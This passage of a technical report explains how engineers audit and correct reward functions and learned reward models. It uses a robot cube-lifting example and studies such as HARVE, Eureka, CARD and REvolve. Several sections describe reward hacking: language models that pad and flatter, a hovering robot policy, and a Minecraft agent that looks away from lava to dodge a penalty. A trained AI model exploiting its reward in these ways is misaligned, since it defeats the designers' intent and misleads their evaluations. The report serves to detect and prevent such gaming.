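Engineers can also correct some reward models without retraining them. The last layer of such a model is a list of weights $w$, and the score is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the answer. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collect flawed answers that fooled the reward model and find the direction $v$ in which their representations differ from those of sound answers. With a single direction of length 1, the edit is

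$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha (w \cdot v)\, v$$

If $w$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives (0, 4), and moving an answer along $v$ no longer affects its score. Setting $\alpha$ to 1.25 gives (−0.75, 4), which turns the old bonus into a small penalty. The researchers chose a value above 1 for all eight reward models they tested, so every edit did more than remove the preference.

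Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than with the better of two retraining methods. So learned reward models can be edited quickly too. But the engineer needs examples to find the direction, and can't tell from the new weights what else the edit affects. One reward model's accuracy on hard maths comparisons fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent after the edit.

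The HARVE experiments tested only the reward model. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made similar edits and then trained two language models on an edited reward. The trained models padded and flattered less, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to be about as good. This is good evidence that correcting a learned reward can correct behaviour.

A less biased reward doesn't improve everything, however. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) redesigned a reward model to rely less on features such as length. After one language model was trained on it, the model's score for following instructions rose from 44.9 to 52.4 percent, but its score for choosing sensible sentence endings fell from 72.5 to 60.7 percent.

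Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in this kind of training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has succeeded, even if the auditor knows the true reward for each answer, because a policy trained on the corrected reward will produce different answers. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the new reward and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

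### Changing the prompt, the rule or the model

The prompt is the easiest part of a vision-language score to change, but the effects of changing it are hard to limit. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can produce contradictory rewards for the same robot movement. An auditor should therefore treat a reworded prompt as a new reward and rescore the old videos. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes an automatic search for better wording that uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to reduce false reports of success while keeping the true ones.

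Engineers can also change how they use the model's answer. *VLAW* (2026), which describes a robot-training system, found that its reward model too often classified failed runs as successes. It then counted a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled runs, this greatly reduced the number of false successes. The new rule is a readable line of code, though it may also reject some real successes.

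A third option is to retrain the model. Lee and colleagues made examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions and by cutting videos off before the robot had finished. A reward model trained with these examples led to more successes on a real robot than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, although rewards provided by people still worked better. If the camera's view doesn't include the outcome, none of these corrections will help, and the engineer has to change the frames.

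### Does editing a rubric change the policy?

It is unclear how reliably people can edit an unwanted preference out of a rubric and get a better policy as a result, even though a rubric looks easier still to edit than a program because anyone can rewrite a sentence. Sodhi and colleagues, whose ARGO method describes a reward model as a rubric, raise this uncertainty and call for experiments that edit a rubric, train a policy against a judge that uses it, and check for both the intended change and new faults.

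In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment, although their rubric accompanies the training examples and doesn't set the reward. They added seven words to the rubric to clarify which facts count as common knowledge, then continued training the same policy twice, once with each version. The edited version led to a higher score on a conversation test (6.83 against 6.42) and a slightly lower one on a reasoning test (17.8 against 18.1). They compared only one run of each, and the feedback behind the edit came partly from the test questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether such edits work in general.

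The final version of a rubric may also account for little of a policy's improvement. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the rubric during training as the policy's mistakes change. On a set of hard health questions, the method raised accuracy from 8.83 to 13.02. Retraining from the start with only the final rubric raised it to just 9.04, or 5 percent of the gain. On a second test, the final rubric alone produced 20.7 percent of the gain. Reward code that engineers revise partway through training could have the same problem, so an auditor should ask for every version and when each was in use.

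### A quick edit and a slow test

A flaw in code can be corrected more precisely than one in a learned reward model. An engineer who changes a penalty from 0.9 to 1.1 knows exactly what has changed, can undo it, and can be sure that every unrelated term still returns the same numbers. An edit to a learned model's last layer is also exact and reversible, but it can change the score of almost any answer.

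Editing a reward program takes almost no effort, but testing the edit can take a lot of computation. Testing a one-character change as thoroughly as Field and colleagues tested their best reward programs would take 40 billion simulation steps.

Precise edits are most useful when the new policy still misbehaves. With code, the engineer can change one term at a time and compare the resulting policies, training each version several times to allow for chance. After retraining a reward model, the engineer would find it harder to tell which of the changes in its scoring had caused the problem.

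## How people can review reward code, step by step

Training a policy takes most of the time and compute needed to test a reward, so reviewers should look for as many mistakes as possible before training starts. Nobody seems to have tested a complete review procedure, but some evidence supports most of the individual steps. The first five steps below come before training, and the rest come during or after it.

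| Step | Who does it | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the goal | The person who wants the task done | Requirements that the code leaves out | Requirements nobody thinks of |
| Read each term | An engineer | Wrong signs, units and ranges | Sensible terms with a bad total |
| Compare whole episodes | An engineer | Rewards that pay more for the wrong behaviour | Behaviour nobody imagines |
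| Ask for a critique | A language model | Code that contradicts its comments | Rules nobody has told the model |
| Score stored rollouts | Software | Known failures that outscore successes | New kinds of failure |
| Log each term | Software, with an engineer reading the log | Terms that dominate or never pay | Anything the terms don't measure |
| Watch rollouts | People who know the task | Strange or harmful behaviour | Force, exact speed and rare events |
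| Change the environment | An engineer, with software to help | Rewards that work only in familiar situations | Situations the simulator can't produce |
| Record changes and approvals | Whoever approves the reward | Lost terms and unexplained edits | Flaws that every version shares |

### Write down the goal first

Reviewers should write down the goal before reading the code, because they can easily mistake the program's definition of success for the real one. For the cube task, the goal might be for the robot to lift the cube to the target height, hold it there for two seconds and finish promptly, without dropping the cube or hitting the table. A short list of likely failures is also useful, because several later steps compare failures with success.

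The description can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports inaccurate task descriptions in its own experiments. It also notes that descriptions usually state what to achieve but leave out much of how to achieve it. In the cube task, "finish promptly" is the kind of requirement people leave out because it seems obvious.

### Check every term with numbers

An engineer then notes the sign, unit, range and frequency of each reward term. The safest way to find the sign is to put two values into the formula and see whether the result rises or falls. This check would have revealed Eureka's reversed speed penalty in about a minute.

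In the cube program, the reach and lift terms both give reward on every step, while the bonus is given only once. The lift term also has no upper limit, so a robot that holds the cube at twice the target height gets 4 points from that term instead of 2. The engineer should also find the code that calculates `held_seconds`, because the cube program takes that number as an input.

Kaufman and colleagues' experiment with assertions showed that reading alone is unreliable. Nobody has tested whether working out values would have helped those programmers, but it makes a reader examine the code as well as the comments.

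### Eight checks from research on self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) presents the most developed set of checks and applies all eight to rewards from 19 published papers on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. The table also applies the checks to the cube program.

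| Check | What to look for | Cube program |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payments for a method instead of an outcome, with no safeguard | Fails: reach and lift pay for position |
| Preference order | A worse episode that earns more than a better one | Fails: hovering earns more than finishing |
| Risk tolerance | Too little lost for a dangerous outcome | Unclear: nobody has said how often the robot may drop the cube |
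| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in rollouts that the reward pays for | Needs a trained policy, but hovering is likely |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Fails: nothing covers force or hitting the table |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that pay for the same outcome | Warning: lift and the bonus both depend on height |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one algorithm did well | Needs a record of how the weights arose |
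| Incomplete specification | A missing discount factor, time step or ending rule | Warning: the discount factor and time step are missing |

The preference check finds the main flaw in the cube program. Suppose the robot has the cube at 95 percent of the target height and 140 steps remain. Hovering there pays 1 for reach and 1.9 for lift, or 2.9 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth

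$$2.9 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{140}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 219$$

Finishing gives the agent the bonus of 50, plus 3 for that step, and no reward after that. Hovering gives more total reward than finishing immediately whenever at least 21 steps remain.

Knox and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in published rewards. They compared the total reward for crashing halfway to a destination with the total for staying parked. They could calculate both totals for nine rewards, and the crash had the higher total in seven of them.

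The risk check asks how safe driving must be before it earns as much as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for an episode, the share of trips that must succeed is the $p$ that solves

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Suppose parking earns 0, arriving earns 100 and crashing halfway earns −50. Then $p$ is one third, so driving earns the same average reward as parking when there are two crashes for every safe arrival. On 10-kilometre trips, that is one crash every 10 kilometres. To demand no more than one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to set the crash reward to about −10 million.

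Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this hardly matters.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. One reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues applied the checks themselves, so the results don't show how well other reviewers would do. But leading journals and conferences had published most of these papers, so ordinary peer review evidently doesn't catch such flaws.

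### Two ways to stop the hovering

Raising the bonus above 219 doesn't fix the problem, because the robot can hover first and still collect the bonus at the end. The table gives the discounted total for each choice with 140 steps left. For simplicity, it counts finishing as a single step, although the robot would have to hold the cube for two seconds.

| What the robot does | Bonus of 50 | Bonus of 250 | Bonus of 300 | Bonus of 50, with payment for progress |
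|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 53 | 253 | 303 | 47 |
| Hovers until time runs out | 219 | 219 | 219 | −3 |
| Hovers, then finishes on the last step | 231 | 281 | 293 | 9 |

Each step of delay earns the robot almost 3 points and shrinks the reward for finishing by 1 percent. Finishing at once is therefore the best choice only if it earns at least 300 points, which requires a bonus of at least 297. With a discount factor of 0.995, finishing would have to earn 600. The lift term also has no limit, so a robot that holds the cube at twice the target height earns 5 points per step, and even a bonus of 300 is then too small.

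The other correction pays for progress instead of position. It uses potential shaping, the method described earlier that can't change which policy is best:

```python
GAMMA = 0.99                       # must match the discount used in training

def potential(d, h):
    return (1 - math.tanh(5 * d)) + 2 * min(h, 1)

def progress(before, after, episode_over):
    return GAMMA * (0 if episode_over else after) - before
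```

The new reward is the progress term plus the original bonus. `before` and `after` are the potentials on two successive steps. Hovering at a potential of 2.9 now gives a reward of 0.99 × 2.9 − 2.9, or −0.029, per step, and delay also shrinks the bonus. The new version also limits the lift term, although shaping would already have removed any lasting gain from lifting the cube too high.

Rewarding progress is the better correction, because the engineer doesn't have to recalculate the bonus whenever a weight changes. It also keeps the true reward separate from the shaping, as Knox and colleagues recommend. But the function has to store information from the previous step, and many rewards become small or negative, which makes them harder to interpret one at a time. Policies may also learn faster or slower than before, so the engineer still has to train some.

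A policy that can tell how much time remains could maximize the original reward by hovering until the last step and then finishing the task. An auditor who measured only the success rate would see a perfect score, so they should also measure how long the robot takes.

### Ask a model to criticise the code

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested using a language model to review reward code for the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes the program with comments explaining its plan. Then GPT-4, under a separate prompt, checks whether the code matches the comments, the requirements and the facts of the game. If the program fails the check, GPT-4 revises it, for up to three rounds.

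On a task where the agent had to find diamonds underground, adding the critique raised the success rate from 35.1 to 40.5 percent. When another GPT-4 prompt was also analysing failed runs, the critique raised it less, from 43.1 to 45.2 percent. Li and colleagues give the example of a penalty that refers to "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava", which a tired human reader could easily miss.

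The analysis of failed runs found different problems. One agent moved back and forth to collect a reward meant for exploring. After GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view, the agent learned to look up or down to keep the lava out of sight. The penalty worked as written, so a reviewer reading the code would have had to imagine this trick to catch it.

The critique also didn't involve judging the size of a reward, because Li and colleagues fixed rewards at 1 for final outcomes and 0.1 for intermediate ones. A flaw like the cube program's can still occur, since eleven intermediate rewards add up to more than one final reward. A reviewer of the cube program should give the model the written goal and the list of failures, and ask it to calculate the total reward for each.

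### Score old rollouts before training again

If the engineer has rollouts from earlier policies, software can check whether a new reward gives more to the successful ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built this check into a system called CARD. It gives each rollout of $T$ steps the score

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

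where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. CARD compares successful rollouts with failed ones and trains a policy only if the successful ones usually score higher, with a threshold of 0.8. Otherwise, it tells the language model how often they did and shows it an example of each. On a task where a robot had to unlock a door, the model responded by adding a large payment for success, and the success rate rose considerably.

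Sun and colleagues divide an episode's total reward by its number of steps because successful episodes often end early, so a long failure can collect more reward by lasting longer. But training maximises the total, and a policy can exploit that difference. Suppose two robots both earn an average of 1.5 per step for 60 steps in the original cube program. One gets the bonus on the 60th step, which ends its episode, while the other hovers for the remaining 140. The successful run has a discounted total of about 96 and the hovering run about 188. Dividing by length gives 1.59 for success and 0.94 for hovering. The cube program would therefore pass CARD's check even though hovering earns the larger total, so an engineer should compare the totals too.

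Failures that come close to success, such as a cube held just below the target, make a harder test than random behaviour. Random behaviour may be too easy to tell from success, since the screen in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* relied on it and rejected nothing. An engineer can write near misses by hand if no policy has produced them yet.

### What to log and what to watch

During training, software should record how much each term contributes to the total reward. If a policy trained on the original cube reward learned to hover, the log would show the reach and lift terms near their highest expected values, no bonus, and every episode lasting the full 200 steps. Where possible, the logging code should be separate from the reward program, because the language model that wrote both for Text2Touch logged one term with the wrong sign.

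It is less clear how much such logs improve rewards. Eureka's scores fell without them. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and feedback on individual terms was not among the four that clearly helped. A language model used the logs in both cases, so a person might benefit more or less from them.

People should then watch the trained policy, preferably with specific questions in mind. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people helped correct a learned reward for a robot arm carrying a mug. The robot had learned too little about one requirement, such as staying away from a laptop, and participants gave it new demonstrations. Each person did this under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the requirement it was unsure about.

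Watching the robot first helped no more than having no guidance. In both cases the corrected reward was slightly worse on average, while it improved slightly when the robot named the requirement. The comparison was biased towards naming, because the robot always named the right requirement and the method gave those demonstrations special weight. The participants were also giving demonstrations, not reviewing code, but the result suggests that showing someone a video and asking for general comments may not achieve much. For the cube, it would be better to ask how long the robot waits once the cube is near the target.

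### Feedback from people who don't read the code

Several systems let people improve a reward without reading it, by commenting on the behaviour it produces, as in the Text2Reward experiment with the robot that had to lie down. Xie and colleagues also tried this on a task where a robot had to stack one cube on another, and two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent in some cases. The gains were smaller when the first program was poor, so comments on behaviour may not be enough to fix a badly designed reward.

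Eureka can also work from written comments instead of a score. Ma and colleagues used such comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. It ran more slowly than under Eureka's usual policy, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared the videos preferred it. Eureka can also start from a reward that a person wrote. On every task where Ma and colleagues tried this, the result beat both the human reward and Eureka's own. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but worse at turning them into a reward.

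*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) relies on people even more. It writes reward programs for driving, running and opening a door with a robot hand. People watch pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The Elo system, used to rank chess players, converts these choices into a rating for each reward program. GPT-4 then changes one term of a highly rated program or combines terms from two, and REvolve keeps the new program if its rating is at least average for its group.

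In REvolve, people judge videos and GPT-4 does all the editing of the reward code, although Hazra and colleagues argue that readable code makes the system more suitable for uses where safety matters, such as driving. Text2Reward also has people judge videos and leaves the editing to GPT-4. In Eureka's running experiment, someone apparently did look at the code, since they asked for a penalty that GPT-4 had removed. These systems open reward design to people who can't program, which is valuable, but a reward can go through every round of human feedback without anyone reading it, and the feedback covers only what happened to appear in the videos.

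Software can replace the people who judge the videos. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a version of REvolve that ranks programs by a benchmark score. This version did best of six published methods on three of the paper's four test suites, but those results give no evidence about the value of human feedback.

REvolve would be easy to combine with code review. Many of its revisions change a single term, so a reader could compare the old and new versions in a minute or two before the next round of training.

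### Look for situations where the reward misleads

A reward can work everywhere the designer has tried it and fail somewhere else, as the water-and-food rewards did when the layout changed. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed a way to search for such places. Their method treats the designer's current reward as evidence about the right one. It keeps a set of alternative weights that would also explain the designer's choices so far, and looks for a new environment $M$ with a high value of

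$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(w \mid M)\right]$$

$H(w)$ measures the uncertainty about the weights $w$, and the last term is the uncertainty expected after the designer has chosen a reward for $M$. Suppose four sets of weights seem equally likely, which is two bits of uncertainty. The designer's answer would not reduce that uncertainty on a road where all four sets lead to the same driving. If two of them make the car overtake and two make it wait, the answer removes one bit.

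He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had 10 minutes to learn the features of a simplified driving task, then adjusted the reward over four rounds. They worked with environments that the method proposed, random environments, and environments that looked difficult because other cars and obstacles were close. In a separate set of test environments, the rewards developed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

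Environments that looked difficult were often repetitive, and the experts' earlier rewards already handled them. The proposed environments revealed subtler problems, including cars that narrowly avoided a collision. These cars broke none of the researchers' seven scoring rules, so checking only for violations would have missed the problem.

The driving task used a weighted sum of six features, and the software could calculate the best route directly. The search would be much slower for rewards that require a full training run for every test, and He and Dragan leave that problem open. An engineer can still apply the idea by hand. In the cube task, a very low target would expose the unlimited lift term, because a robot that holds the cube at four times the target height would collect 8 points per step from lift alone.

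### Keep every version

Whoever approves a reward should record the code, the rules that define success and end an episode, the discount factor and the time limit. They should also note what changed and why, who read the program and which rollouts they watched. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. The researchers had to write to the other nine teams.

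Old versions are useful because revisions can make a reward worse. When Sun and colleagues let CARD revise its rewards a third time, performance fell considerably on two of nine tasks. They suspect the language model was making unwanted changes to rewards that already worked.

### Which changes need a person?

Reading every program from one Eureka search could take more than a working week, so people have to choose what to read. They can rely on software alone when somebody has already specified the correct result precisely. If an engineer renames variables or tidies the code, software can run both versions on stored rollouts and thousands of random inputs and flag any difference in output. It can also check that a penalty grows with speed, that a term stays within its limits, or that successful rollouts still get the highest rewards.

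People need to review changes that could alter the goal, including a new definition of success, a different rule for ending an episode, a deleted term, and any new reward that the policy can collect on every step. Software can first calculate whether a changed weight alters which behaviour on the list receives the most reward. If it does, a person needs to review the change.

A reviewer should always ask whether the policy can affect how long an episode lasts. If it can, adding or subtracting the same amount at every step may look harmless but change which policy is best. In the cube program, adding 1 point to every step makes hovering even more attractive, while subtracting 3 would make finishing the better choice. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same, although it might affect training.

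A narrower search also leaves less code to read. CARD writes one program and revises it twice, so a person could read all three versions in half an hour at most. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that CARD did worse than methods that used about ten times as much training, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected from the difference in computation. Where mistakes could do serious harm, it may be worth accepting a slightly weaker policy so that somebody can read every program the search produces.

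People should also read a random sample of the changes that automated checks approve. If a check has accepted hundreds of programs in a row, somebody should give it a program with a known mistake to see whether it rejects it.
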